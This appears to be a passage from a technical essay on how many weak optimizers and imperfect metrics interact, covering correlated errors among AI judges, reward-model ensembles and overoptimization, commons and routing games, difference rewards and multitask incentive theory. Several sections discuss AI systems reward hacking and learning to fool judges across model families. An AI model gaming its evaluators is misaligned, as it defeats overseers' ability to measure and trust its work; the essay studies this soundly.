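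Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market using real CVs, in which every firm interviews its top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms had random, unrelated preferences, about 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, around 20 percent got none. Some of this exclusion is legitimate, because weak applicants should do badly at many firms, so the exclusion rate can be high even when the firms are choosing well.

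For the averaging formula, the correlation between errors is more useful than the rate of agreement. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured this correlation for nine models from seven developers. The models judged 1,000 pairs of sentences, deciding whether one followed from the other, contradicted it or did neither, and Kohli compared their answers with the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were equivalent to about 2.2 independent ones. At that correlation, any number of similar models would be equivalent to at most 2.6. The corresponding figure for the human annotators was 5.8.

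The panel's majority vote was right 72.0 percent of the time, and its best single member 71.8 percent. Kohli estimates that independent judges with the same individual error rates would have reached about 94 percent. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, while the expected number under independence is less than one. If the correlation in the normal example above were 0.39, nine metrics would give a mean G of 2.79, and an unlimited number 2.86.

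Models seem even more alike in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares the errors of three models on 568 questions and finds correlations between 0.74 and 0.82. It gives 0.1 to 0.3 as the usual range among human forecasters, but that range comes from earlier research, so the size of the contrast is uncertain. Still, at a correlation of 0.77, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to only 1.3 independent ones.

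Pairwise correlations also don't determine how often all the judges fail together. Suppose three judges are each wrong half the time, and any two of them err independently. If all three are independent, they are all wrong one time in eight. If instead the number of wrong judges is always odd, with each of the four possible patterns equally likely, every pair is still independent, but all three are wrong one time in four. If the number is always even, again with four equally likely patterns, they are never all wrong.

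Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, found evidence that models all fail together more often than their pairwise correlations predict. The study covered 67 models from 21 providers, including leading models from the first half of 2026. On a set of 330 competition mathematics problems, all 67 models failed on the same 17, or 5.2 percent. A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted about 2.1 percent, so the observed rate was about 2.5 times the predicted one, with a 90 percent interval of 1.7 to 3.4. The averaging formula also uses only pairwise correlations, so it gives the right variance but can miss joint failures that would turn up under strong selection. Chen also warns that the correlation between right-or-wrong records understates how closely the underlying errors are related, which suggests that using Kohli's 0.39 in the normal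 example is too optimistic.

All these studies are harder to interpret because, as Afrin and Shihab prove, noise in the answer key looks exactly like an error that all the judges share. If the key is wrong, every model that answers correctly appears to make the same mistake. This could account for some of Chen's 17 problems. It could matter more in Kohli's data, which deliberately include many sentences on which people disagreed.

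### Ensembles of reward models

The most direct tests come from AI training, where developers actually optimize against the combined metric. A reward model scores answers as a human judge might, and developers train or filter language models to score well on it. An ensemble combines several reward models, much as the k parties above combine their metrics.

In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023) trained ensembles of five reward models that differed only in their random seeds. A much larger reward model served as the true goal and supplied the training labels. In some runs, the researchers flipped 25 percent of these labels to imitate human disagreement. The optimizer picked the highest-scoring of up to 12,500 answers, which is nearly 14 bits of selection.

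Ensembles improved the final result by about 30 percent with clean labels and by up to about 75 percent with noisy ones. With noisy labels, the true score still fell under strong selection when the five models' scores were simply averaged. Two more cautious rules prevented this: using the lowest of the five scores, or subtracting a penalty when the scores differed. When the researchers trained a language model against the ensemble instead of only filtering its answers, these rules reduced the problem but eliminated it only with an extra penalty for moving away from the original model.

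*Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) used human-annotated data and varied how much the reward models had in common. Five models were pretrained from scratch and each was fine-tuned five times, giving 25 reward models for each task and model size. All 25 were about equally accurate on ordinary data, but they often scored answers that an optimizer had selected differently from one another, particularly if they had been pretrained separately. Ensembles of separately pretrained models worked better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning, and both worked better than a single model.

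Averaging left some errors in every ensemble because all the reward models favoured the same habits. Systems trained for factual accuracy wrote summaries that were too short, those trained for summary quality wrote summaries that were too long, and assistants overused formulaic answers. The two studies are compatible because five models trained on randomly corrupted labels have many separate errors that can cancel, while models trained on the same human preferences also learn some of the same errors.

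Later work supports both sides. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that if a proxy is close to the true reward on the original model's outputs, the gains from optimizing it carry over to the true reward, and that averaging can bring the proxy closer. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines 53,447 cases in which an AI grader wrongly gave credit. The weaker of two graders made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the stronger one, but both graders' mistakes fell into three types in nearly the same proportions. The two graders could still have erred on different answers. However, *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), a survey, reports that a system that learns to fool one judge can also fool judges from other model families.

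Disagreement among the judges can't reveal such shared errors, as Afrin and Shihab prove. If an answer's true quality were higher by any amount and every judge's error were lower by the same amount, all the scores would stay the same. Someone who sees only the scores therefore cannot tell an excellent answer from one that every judge overrates. Penalties for disagreement, like the one Coste and colleagues used, catch only the errors that judges do not share.

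Afrin and Shihab also show how averaging trades off against search when errors have tails no thicker than a normal distribution's. If an optimizer picks the best of K options by an average whose error has variance v, the expected loss of G compared with the best available option is at most 2√(2v ln K). The bound therefore stays the same if v halves and the number of bits of selection doubles, for example from the best of 32 to the best of 1,024. If the correlation between judges is 0.5, adding any number of judges can offset at most that doubling.

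In one of their audits, four reward models were equivalent to only about 1.5 independent ones. In another, panels of up to five judges chose among 32 attempts at each of 120 school mathematics problems. At least one attempt was correct for 37 percent of the problems. The full panel picked a correct one for 10 percent, about 3 percentage points more than single judges did on average. None of the more elaborate ways of combining scores clearly did better than a plain average. The attempts came from a very small language model that was rarely right, so these figures may not apply to stronger systems.

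*Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) trains a system against all proxies that correlate strongly enough with the true reward, including ones nobody has built. This avoids relying on a few existing judges that may share a blind spot. But it selects proxies by correlation, and when errors have thick tails, a high correlation across ordinary options is weak evidence of how well a proxy matches the true reward on extreme ones.

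## Small actions that add up through a shared resource or limit

Many weak optimizers can together do serious damage even when each one's metric accurately measures what it achieved. The recorded weight of a fishing boat's catch may be exactly right, but it doesn't show how many fish remain. If many boats fish the same stock, the harm depends on their total catch, which no single boat's metric measures.

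### Two models with a threshold

Group overoptimization is the first of Manheim's two small models of accidental steering. All parties push up the same quantity M. The goal G equals M when M is at most a, but above a the relationship reverses and G = a − M. No party can raise M by as much as a on its own, but together they can, and the result is an extremal failure.

In the second model, catastrophic threshold failure, each party i controls a separate variable xᵢ, and its metric is simply that variable. The goal depends on the sum of all the variables:

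Mᵢ = xᵢ

G = b + Σxⱼ if Σxⱼ ≤ T

G = b − Σxⱼ if Σxⱼ > T

Suppose the constant b is 0, the threshold T is 1, and each party pushes 0.15. Six parties produce a total of 0.90, so G is 0.90. A seventh raises the total to 1.05, and G drops to −1.05. Each party's metric is still 0.15. The seventh party pushed no harder than the other six, and G would return to 0.90 if any one of the seven stopped.

A single party that pushes 1.05 does the same harm, but it can see the total and, if it knows the threshold, stop at 1, where G is highest. Seven parties could also reach that point by pushing 1/7 each, provided they know there are seven of them. Manheim stresses that the parties fail even though they are collaborating, because they can't see one another's variables. Parties may also prefer variables that nobody else is manipulating, since those are likely to be easier to move and more rewarding. This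 makes the total even harder to observe.

Seeing the total helps less if nobody knows where the threshold is. Up to that point every extra push raises G at the same rate, so good results don't show that the threshold is near. A single party would know that its own last step caused the collapse and could reverse it, but seven parties would not know which of them should withdraw, and if they all did, G would be 0. Some damage can't be reversed quickly by anyone. In Manheim's fishing example, groups in several regions see only their local catch, the fish population collapses once the combined catch is too large, and recovery is very slow.

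In this model, limiting each party's effort to x keeps N parties safe only if N·x is at most T. Any fixed limit above zero therefore stops protecting them once N exceeds T/x.

### The commons game

In the threshold models, the amount each party pushes is fixed in advance, but in the commons game the parties choose it. In the version in the lecture notes *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes*, N users share a resource, such as a pasture. Crowding reduces the yield from each unit of use to 1 − X, where X is total use, so a user who takes an amount x gets a payoff of x(1 − X). If X exceeds 1, nobody gets anything.

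Suppose the other users take t between them. The remaining user's payoff is x(1 − t − x), which is highest at x = (1 − t)/2. If all users take the same amount, then t = (N − 1)x, and solving for x gives the Nash equilibrium:

x = 1/(N + 1)

Total use is then N/(N + 1), and the total payoff is N/(N + 1)². The maximum total payoff is 1/4, reached when total use is 1/2. At equilibrium, the group therefore gets a fraction 4N/(N + 1)² of that maximum.

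| Number of users | Use by each | Total use | Share of the best total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.09 | 0.91 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.99 | 4% |

In this game, many small optimizers do much worse than one large one. As the group grows, each user takes less, but the group as a whole loses more. Each extra unit of use lowers the yield of every unit already in use. A sole user bears all of that loss, while one of ten equal users bears a tenth of it and so has less reason to hold back.

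Restraint by one user doesn't solve the problem. Under the best plan for ten users, each takes 0.05 and receives 0.025, three times the equilibrium payoff. But if nine users follow this plan, the tenth does best by taking 0.275, which triples its payoff again. A limit of 0.05 per user would enforce the plan. With twenty users, the same limit would have no effect because each would choose slightly less than 0.05, and total use would still reach 0.95.

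The table shows the best case, and worse equilibria exist. If ten users each take 1/9, everyone's payoff is zero, and no user can improve its own payoff because the other nine already exhaust the resource.

The number of parties matters less when they have an alternative to the shared resource. In another version of the model in the same notes, each party can stay out and receive 0.1, or join and receive 1.1 − 0.1m, where m is the number who join. The group does best if five join, but nine or ten join at equilibrium. Any further parties stay out, so the group's loss is the same with a thousand parties as with ten.

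More elaborate models give mixed results. *The Tragedy of the Commons in Multi-Population Resource Games* (Vahmian and Paarporn, 2026) studies several populations, each with a representative who decides how heavily to exploit a common resource. The resource deteriorates as the number of populations grows, but under some conditions it never runs out.

The game also leaves out communication and property rights. Ostrom (2008), in *Tragedy of the Commons*, finds considerable evidence for the pessimistic prediction in large groups whose members don't communicate and have no rights to the resource. Ocean fisheries are given as an obvious case. In other settings, many users have created institutions to govern their own resources. The percentages in the table are therefore predictions for users who cannot make or enforce agreements.

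### Conflicts of interest and proxy failures

If each user's goal in the commons game is its own payoff, no metric fails. M and G coincide, so distortion is zero even if the pasture is bare. The problem is then a conflict of interest among the users.

Overuse of a shared resource is a proxy failure when all the metrics are meant to serve a single goal. Suppose a company wants high total profit but rewards each branch for its own profit, and the branches compete for the same customers. Branch profit is then a proxy for company profit, and the harm a branch does to the others is the proxy's error. If the commons equations describe the branches, ten of them lose two thirds of the profit the company could have made. Manheim's catastrophic threshold model also describes a proxy failure, because everyone has the same goal G.

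People who build groups of artificial agents are in a similar position to the company. Wolpert and Tumer observe in *An Introduction to Collective Intelligence* (1999) that such a designer can choose everything the agents want, whereas a regulator has to modify the incentives of people who already have their own goals. A conflict between the agents is therefore a fault in the metrics the designer gave them.

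Even when there is clearly one goal, which outcome is better can depend on what that goal is. In Cournot competition, a standard model of markets, firms choose how much to produce, and the price falls as total output rises. If the price is 1 − X and production costs nothing, a firm's profit is x(1 − X), exactly as in the commons game. Ten competing firms together make a third of the profit that a cartel would make, and the price is 0.09 instead of 0.50. *Nash Equilibria and Pareto Efficient Outcomes* points out that the best outcome for the firms is undesirable because the calculation leaves out their customers.

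Suppose G also counts what customers gain by paying less than they would have been willing to pay. A single firm then achieves 75 percent of the maximum G, and ten competing firms achieve 99 percent. The firms behave the same way under either definition of G, but under this one many small optimizers achieve a higher G than one large one.

### How much selfish routing can cost

Computer scientists have asked how large such losses can get across a whole class of games. *Worst-case Equilibria* (Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou, 1999) proposed dividing the cost of the worst Nash equilibrium by the lowest possible cost. This ratio, now known as the price of anarchy, measures what a group loses through lack of coordination rather than lack of information or computing power.

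In one of Koutsoupias and Papadimitriou's examples, two users each send one unit of traffic over one of two identical links. If each user chooses a link by tossing a coin, neither can do better by choosing differently. The expected load on the busier link is then 1.5, while it would be 1 if they used separate links. They prove that for two identical links, the ratio of the expected load on the busier link at equilibrium to the lowest achievable load is never more than 1.5, however many users there are.

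Roughgarden and Tardos (2001) prove a similar result for total travel time in road networks in *How Bad is Selfish Routing?*. They assume that each driver is a negligible part of the traffic and takes the quickest route. If the delay on every road is linear (a fixed time plus an amount proportional to the traffic), total travel time at equilibrium is at most 4/3 of the minimum, regardless of the number of drivers or the layout of the network.

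A two-road example that the economist Pigou discussed in 1920 reaches this limit. One road always takes an hour. The other takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. The second road is never slower than the first, so everyone takes it, and everyone needs an hour. If half the drivers took the first road instead, they would still need an hour, but the rest would need only 30 minutes. The average would be 45 minutes, so the average when everyone takes the second road is 60/45, or 4/3, times as long.

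The mathematics is the same as in the commons game, although this loss seems much milder. Compared with sending everyone down the fixed one-hour road, the time saved is x(1 − x), which is also the total payoff in the commons game. At equilibrium the drivers save nothing, but they could have saved an average of 15 minutes. The price of anarchy looks moderate because it also includes the 45 minutes that no plan could have avoided.

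The loss here also grows with the number of decision-makers. Suppose N delivery companies each control an equal share of the traffic and minimize their own drivers' total travel time. Under the commons formula, total travel time is then 4 percent above the minimum for two companies, 22 percent for ten and 32 percent for a hundred. The loss never exceeds a third, however large N is.

Giving drivers another route can also make all their trips longer. In an example from the mathematician Braess, two routes each combine a road that always takes an hour with a road that takes x hours when a fraction x of the drivers use it. Traffic splits evenly, and the trip takes 90 minutes. If planners add an instant connection between the routes, every driver uses it to take both roads that slow with traffic and avoid both hour-long roads, and the trip takes two hours.

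### When the one-third limit fails

The limit depends on delays being linear. If Pigou's congestible road takes xᵖ hours instead, every driver still takes it and spends an hour. For p = 10, the best plan sends 79 percent of drivers that way and cuts the average to 17 minutes. As p grows, the best average approaches zero, so the ratio has no upper limit. When p is large, the road has nearly no delay until it is almost full, so it resembles a threshold. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) notes that when delays are polynomials of degree at most d, the worst ratio grows roughly as d/log d.

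Roughgarden and Tardos prove a weaker guarantee that also covers delays that rise steeply with traffic. As long as extra traffic never makes a road faster, total travel time at equilibrium is no higher than an ideal planner could achieve when routing twice as much traffic.

The one-third limit also depends on each driver's traffic being negligible. Awerbuch, Azar and Epstein (2005), in *The Price of Routing Unsplittable Flow*, let each user control a noticeable amount of traffic and send it all along one path. With linear delays, the worst ratio rises from 4/3 to 2.5 if all users have the same amount of traffic, and to about 2.618 if they don't. Many tiny users therefore have a better worst case than fewer large ones, though the order may be different in a particular network.

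Typical losses can be much lower. In Pigou's network with linear delay, *Improving the Price of Anarchy for Selfish Routing via Coordination Mechanisms* (2012) shows that selfish routing causes no loss until traffic exceeds half the amount assumed above. The ratio peaks at that amount and falls back towards 1 as traffic grows. For Singapore, *When is selfish routing bad?* reports an upper estimate of 1.11 to 1.22.

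Other games allow far larger losses. Roughgarden and Tardos (2007), in *Introduction to the Inefficiency of Equilibria*, describe users who split the cost of whichever connection they share. Suppose 100 firms can each use a connection that costs 100 in total or one that costs 1.01. If they all use the expensive one, each pays 1, and a firm that switched alone would pay 1.01. So the group can stay at a total cost of 100 when 1.01 would be enough. All using the cheap connection is also an equilibrium, so the firms only need a way to switch at the same time.

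### When a crowd acts like one optimizer

In some games, a crowd behaves as a single optimizer with its own metric would. In a potential game, whenever one party alone changes its action, a function Φ of everyone's actions changes by the same amount as that party's payoff. If parties take turns improving their own payoffs, each step therefore raises Φ. With finitely many possible states, this process must stop at a Nash equilibrium, where no party can raise Φ by changing only its own action. The distortion then comes from the difference between Φ and G.

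Pigou's example makes this difference visible. Since drivers want low travel times, they collectively minimize a function instead of maximizing it:

- the drivers minimize x²/2 + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1
- total travel time is x² + (1 − x), which is lowest at x = 1/2.

The crowd behaves like one optimizer that counts congestion at half its true weight. Roughgarden and Tardos use this fact to bound the loss in any network with linear delays. Total travel time is always between one and two times the function that the drivers collectively minimize, so at equilibrium it is at most twice the lowest possible total. Their full proof tightens this factor to 4/3.

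The commons game has a potential too, as long as total use stays below 1. If N users take equal amounts, it is

Φ = X − ½(1 + 1/N)X²

while the total payoff is G = X − X². For a single user, Φ and G are identical. As N grows, the weight on crowding falls towards a half, and the difference Φ − G approaches X²/2. The crowd therefore acts like one optimizer with a proxy error that grows with the number of users and is largest when the resource is most crowded.

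Not every game has a potential, and in games without one, parties that keep improving their own payoffs may never settle down.

### Metrics that include the effect on others

A designer can reduce the distortion by making each party's metric include its effect on the others. For roads, this means charging each driver a toll equal to the extra delay they impose on everyone else. On Pigou's congestible road, that extra delay is x, so a driver's own delay plus the toll is 2x. Drivers use the road only until 2x reaches 1, the delay on the other road, so the traffic splits evenly, which minimizes average delay.

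A cruder method is to add a multiple of the total payoff to each party's own payoff. Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, calculate the smallest multiple that makes an outcome with the highest total payoff a Nash equilibrium. A finite multiple is always enough for potential games with finitely many players and actions, but no multiple is enough for the commons game. When total use is at its best level, a tiny increase barely reduces the total payoff but still benefits the user who makes it, so however large the multiple, a user can gain from a small enough increase.

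This negative result applies only to reaching the optimum exactly, but getting close is much easier. If each user's metric is its own payoff plus the total payoff, ten users achieve 92 percent of the best total instead of 33 percent, and a hundred achieve 89 percent instead of 4 percent.

Difference rewards can achieve the optimum exactly. Wolpert, Wheeler and Tumer (1999), in *Collective Intelligence for Control of Distributed Dynamical Systems*, reward each agent according to how much worse off the group would be without its action:

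Dᵢ = G(z) − G(z₋ᵢ, cᵢ)

Here z is the set of all agents' actions, z₋ᵢ is the actions of all agents except i, and cᵢ is a fixed default action for agent i, such as doing nothing. Agent i can't affect the last term, so any change in its action changes Dᵢ and G by the same amount. This makes the game a potential game with potential G.

In the commons game, the formula gives x(1 − X) − x(X − x), which is the user's own payoff minus the loss it causes the others. To calculate this, a user needs only its own use, x, and the total, X. At equilibrium, total use is 1/2, which is the best level.

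Wolpert and colleagues call a system factored if, whenever one agent alone changes its action, its reward rises if and only if the group objective G rises. Rewards that sum to G do not necessarily meet this requirement. In the commons game, the ordinary payoffs sum exactly to the total payoff, and the group still overuses the resource.

Rewarding every agent with G itself also makes a system factored, but in a large group an agent can barely detect its own influence on G. Wolpert and colleagues tested this in a version of the El Farol bar problem, a standard model of crowding. Each week, 168 agents each chose one of seven nights to visit a bar, and they learned from their past rewards. A night with y visitors added y·e^(−y/6) to G, which is highest with six visitors and nearly zero with a large crowd. They compared three rewards after 2,000 weeks.

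| Reward for each agent | What it must know | G in a typical run |
|---|---|---|
| An equal share of its night's value | Attendance on its own night | 3.25 |
| G itself | Attendance on all seven nights | 6.01 |
| Difference reward | Attendance on its own night | 13.05 |

With equal shares, agents kept moving to less crowded nights until every night was similarly overcrowded. With difference rewards, six nights had six visitors each, and the remaining 132 agents went on the seventh night. None of those 132 had a reason to move, because adding a seventh visitor to one of the other nights would slightly lower its value. Agents rewarded with G also learned to perform optimally, but took more than 30 times as long.

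The simulation can maximize a G that ignores how benefits are distributed because its designers set the agents' objectives. Human visitors would probably not accept being one of the 132, so the conflict of interest would return.

Later work generalized the method. *Improving Search Algorithms by Using Intelligent Coordinates* explains that a reward is factored if it equals G minus any quantity that depends only on the other agents' actions, so designers can choose the quantity that makes learning easiest. One option is to subtract the average of G over the actions the agent could have taken. However, *Collectives for the Optimal Combination of Imperfect Objects* notes that a group generally can't be factored while also giving every agent a reward free of interference from the others.

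Factoredness also covers only one agent changing at a time. In the threshold example with seven parties, removing any one of them would raise G from −1.05 to 0.90, so each receives a difference reward of −1.95. All seven therefore have reason to stop, but if they all stop at once, G is 0 instead of the 0.90 it would be if only one stopped.

More basically, the designer must be able to calculate G, including what it would have been without a given agent's action. In the threshold example, this means knowing where the threshold is. If the designer has only a proxy for G, difference rewards align the agents with that proxy. The agents stop working against one another and together act like a single strong optimizer of a flawed metric.

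## Several overseers measuring the same agent

Difference rewards require a designer who can calculate the whole goal. In many organizations, however, several overseers each measure one part of the same agent's work. A headteacher may answer to a ministry for test scores and to parents for their children's happiness. Even if both measures are accurate, the headteacher has less time for one after working on the other, so each overseer's metric affects what the other gets.

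### Effort moves to what is measured

In economics, a principal sets the incentives and an agent does the work. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, model a principal who wants several tasks done but can measure some of them only imprecisely or not at all. The agent chooses how much effort to put into each task, at a personal cost that depends on all the efforts together. The principal sees noisy signals of these efforts and pays a fixed wage plus a bonus per unit of each signal. The agent works on each task until a little more effort would cost as much as it earns. If tasks compete for the agent's time, a bonus on one lowers effort on the others.

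One of their examples is a teacher who teaches both basic skills, which a test measures, and higher-order thinking, which it doesn't. Leave aside noise in the test. Let v₁ be the value of a little more effort on basic skills, v₂ the value of a little more effort on thinking, and d the effort on thinking that each extra unit on basic skills displaces. The best bonus for basic skills is then

bonus = v₁ − d · v₂

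If both kinds of teaching are equally valuable and an extra hour on basic skills displaces half an hour on thinking, the best bonus is half what the basic skills are worth. If it displaces a full hour, the best bonus is zero. If teaching one makes it easier to teach the other, d is negative and the best bonus is larger than v₁. Noise in the test lowers the best bonus when the teacher dislikes risk.

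The formula assumes that teachers teach some higher-order thinking without extra pay. Holmstrom and Milgrom generally assume that people don't mind working up to a point, and they use this to explain why home renovation contracts rarely include a bonus for finishing on time. In their model, the contractor will divide a certain number of hours however the client asks. The client can measure timeliness but not care or helpful advice, and the job is worthless without some of these. They prove that a fixed wage is then the best contract.

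Any bonus for timeliness, however small, would lead the contractor to devote all of the hours to it and reduce the value of the job to zero, because the contractor is otherwise indifferent about how to divide the hours. A contractor who cared even slightly about doing the job well could ignore a small enough bonus or respond to it only a little.

Holmstrom and Milgrom cite fast-food chains as evidence. Franchisees keep at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically get no explicit incentive based on sales or profit. Their explanation is that franchisees also own the long-term value of the restaurant, so strong short-term incentives don't lead them to neglect it. The pattern fits the theory, although the two groups may differ in other ways.

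They also suggest giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the rest to another, so that a bonus for the first worker can't draw effort away from the unmeasured tasks. In their model of job design, the best division makes the two jobs differ as much as possible in how easily they can be measured, even when the workers are identical.

### The angle between the metric and the goal

The economist George Baker proposed a way to measure how far a metric misdirects effort. Suppose that a unit of effort on task i adds gᵢ to the goal and mᵢ to the metric. The lists of g's and m's can each be drawn as an arrow with one coordinate per task, and Baker's measure is the cosine of the angle between the arrows. Budde (2006), in *Performance measure congruity in linear agency models with interactive tasks*, shows that the square of this cosine,

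cos²θ = (Σ gᵢmᵢ)² / (Σ gᵢ² · Σ mᵢ²),

is the share of the best possible surplus (value minus the cost of effort) that the principal can achieve with the metric. This assumes that the tasks don't affect one another, that the cost of effort on each task rises with its square, that the agent doesn't mind risk, and that the principal chooses the best bonus.

Suppose three tasks matter equally. A metric that responds to only one of them yields a third of the best surplus, and a metric that responds equally to two yields two thirds. If a metric responds equally to all three but three times as strongly to a worthless fourth task, such as rehearsing exam tricks, it yields a quarter of the best surplus. The best bonus is also a quarter of what it would be without the fourth task, because a larger one would pay for too much rehearsal.

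Multiplying the metric by ten would change nothing, since the principal could divide the bonus by ten. Only the direction of the arrow matters.

Budde also shows that the angle can be misleading when tasks interact. In one example, only the first of two tasks is valuable but the metric counts both equally, so the formula gives a share of one half. However, if work on either task makes the other easier, the agent should do some of the second task anyway, and the true share is three quarters. For a sufficiently risk-averse agent, this metric even works better than one that tracks the goal perfectly, although both have the same signal-to-noise ratio by the usual measure.

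### An AI system with more qualities than metrics

Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, apply the multitask model to AI systems. Their basic result rests on four axioms:

- the quality of the system's work has at least two dimensions
- the evaluation covers fewer dimensions than there are
- the system responds to the evaluation
- the system has a limited budget of effort, such as computation.

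They also assume that the system behaves as if it were maximizing a weighted sum of its output on every dimension, with diminishing returns to effort on each. Let wᵢ be the true value of dimension i and rᵢ the weight that the evaluation gives it. A fraction λ of the system's motive comes from the evaluation and the rest from the true goal, which training has partly instilled. The effective weights are

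λrᵢ + (1 − λ)wᵢ for measured dimensions

(1 − λ)wᵢ for unmeasured dimensions.

They prove from this that the system never puts more than the ideal effort into an unmeasured dimension and usually puts in less, and that total value is lower than it could be.

An agent divides one unit of effort among three equally valuable tasks, each with a true weight of 1. Output on each task is the square root of the effort spent on it, and half the agent's motivation comes from metrics and half from the true weights. Effort on each task is then proportional to the square of its effective weight. If a metric with weight 1 covers only the first task, the effective weights are 1, 0.5 and 0.5, so the first task gets four times as much effort as either of the others.

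| Measured tasks | Evaluation weight on each | Effort on tasks 1, 2 and 3 | Loss of value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.67, 0.17, 0.17 | 5.7% |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 0.44, 0.44, 0.11 | 3.8% |
| 1 | 3 | 0.89, 0.06, 0.06 | 18.4% |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 0.46, 0.46, 0.07 | 5.7% |
| 1, 2 and 3 | 1 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0% |

Adding a second metric of the same strength cuts the total loss from 5.7 to 3.8 percent, but it also cuts effort on the third task, which remains unmeasured, from 0.17 to 0.11. An overseer who cares mainly about that task is worse off.

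In the last three rows, the total evaluation weight is 3. One overseer who puts all of it on a single task causes the largest loss, and three who divide it equally between the tasks cause none. Here many weak metrics do better than one strong one because they reward effort on different tasks. Three overseers with a weight of 1 each who all measured the first task would have the same effect as one overseer with a weight of 3.

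In this example, the share of the best value that remains equals the cosine of the angle between the true and effective weights. Budde's formula uses the square of the cosine, but the square doesn't appear here because total effort is fixed.

The loss also depends on how much of the agent's motive comes from metrics (λ). With one metric of weight 1, the loss is about 0.1 percent when λ is 0.1 and 31 percent when λ is 0.9. Weak pressure does little damage here, unlike the bonus in the renovation example.

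### Contestable steps in the AI version

Without any metrics, the effective weights in this model are proportional to the true ones, so the system divides its effort perfectly. Adding metrics therefore can't improve the outcome and may worsen it. This result follows from assuming that the system always spends its full budget and that the part of its motive that doesn't come from metrics matches the true goal. In practice, developers use metrics partly because neither assumption is certain to hold.

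Wang and Huang propose a distortion index, which is each effective weight divided by the true weight. Developers can compute the evaluation weights from a reward model and estimate the true weights by asking experts or users. A task's index is informative only in comparison with the indices of the other tasks, so Wang and Huang are wrong in general to interpret an index above 1 as a sign that a measured dimension gets too much effort and an index below 1 as a sign that it gets too little. In the first row of the table, the first task's index is exactly 1, but the task gets twice its ideal effort. If its evaluation weight were 0.8, its index would be 0.9, and it would still get 0.62 instead of 0.33.

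A fifth axiom concerns systems that use tools. Each tool adds a dimension of quality, and so does some fixed share of the possible pairs, since one tool's output may or may not be a suitable input for another. If every pair counts, 10 tools give 55 dimensions and 100 tools give 5,050. Testing every pair takes more and more work, so Wang and Huang expect coverage to fall towards zero as the number of tools grows. With one metric per tool, for example, coverage would fall from 18 percent at 10 tools to 2 percent at 100.

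They conclude that distortion must eventually exceed that of any system with a given level of coverage. This doesn't follow, because the loss doesn't always rise as coverage falls. Suppose again that all dimensions are equally valuable, that each metric has a weight of 1, and that half the motive comes from metrics. If the metrics cover a share p of the dimensions, the share of the best value that remains is

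(1 + p) / √(1 + 3p).

The loss is greatest, at 5.7 percent, when a third of the dimensions are measured. Going from 10 to 100 tools reduces it from 4.9 to 0.9 percent. Each measured dimension still gets four times as much effort as an unmeasured one, but so few are measured that they take little effort from the rest. An evaluator who starts with one metric for a hundred dimensions increases the loss by adding the next few.

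The conclusion would hold if the evaluation put more weight on the dimensions it covers. For example, if a single metric carries a weight equal to the combined value of all the tasks, the loss is 18 percent with three tasks and 80 percent with a hundred. The axioms don't specify how evaluation weights change as the number of tools grows, so they don't determine whether this condition is met.

Wang and Huang argue that a single score, such as a test of whether a finished program works, cannot cover everything because it conveys only one dimension of feedback. But by Baker's measure, a single metric causes no distortion if it responds to every task in proportion to that task's value. Wang and Huang's effective weights leave out this case because they assume that each metric measures a separate dimension. A realistic test of a finished program will still miss some qualities, but how many it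 misses does not depend on the number of scores.

They also acknowledge that effort on a measured quality can improve related unmeasured ones, as when careful reasoning improves both accuracy and coherence. They predict that giving the same AI model more tools will degrade the qualities that nobody evaluates. They leave the experiments and models of several agents to future work.

### When each overseer sets its own incentives

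When several principals each try to influence the same agent, which economists call common agency, the weights on the metrics are no longer given, and the incentives result from a game between the principals. Bernheim and Whinston (1986) prove in *Common Agency* that independent, risk-neutral principals always induce the agent's action at the lowest possible cost, but it may be the wrong action. The action is efficient only if the principals could have achieved the ideal action at the ideal cost by working together.

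*Incentives for Effort* (2009), a set of lecture notes, works through a simple case. Each overseer cares about one task, worth p per unit of output, but can see the results of every task and attach a bonus or a penalty to each. The agent's pay has to cover the cost of effort and the discomfort of an uncertain income. Let z, a measure of how costly the uncertainty is, be the product of the agent's risk aversion, the noise in the results and the rate at which effort becomes more costly. If the overseers set the incentives together, they choose a bonus of p/(1 + z) for each task.

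If the overseers act separately, each offers a larger bonus for its own task and a negative bonus, or penalty, for the others' tasks. A penalty on another overseer's task partly offsets the bonus the agent earns there. The agent then works less on that task and carries less risk, so it will accept a lower fixed wage. The overseer who sets the penalty keeps this saving, while the other overseer loses the output.

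With n overseers, the bonuses and penalties on each task add up to

p / (1 + nz).

In the table, p and z are both 1. Surplus is the value of the output minus the agent's costs of effort and risk, as a share of what the overseers could achieve together.

| Number of overseers | Bonus from the task's own overseer | Bonus from each other overseer | Total bonus | Share of the best surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
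| 1 | 0.50 | none | 0.50 | 100% |
| 2 | 0.67 | −0.33 | 0.33 | 89% |
| 10 | 0.91 | −0.09 | 0.09 | 33% |
| 100 | 0.99 | −0.01 | 0.01 | 4% |

With 100 overseers, each of the other 99 imposes a penalty of only 0.01, but together these penalties cancel almost the entire bonus. The percentages in the last column are the same as in the commons game, and the cause is similar. Each overseer gets the full saving from its penalty but bears none of the loss to the task's own overseer.

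The size of the effect depends heavily on z. If z is 0.1, ten overseers still achieve 80 percent of the best surplus. If the agent doesn't mind risk, z is zero, the penalties disappear, and the number of overseers makes no difference. This agrees with Bernheim and Whinston's condition, because overseers working together could achieve the ideal result when z is zero. The dependence on risk aversion also limits what the model implies for AI systems, which may have nothing that corresponds to a dislike of uncertain pay.

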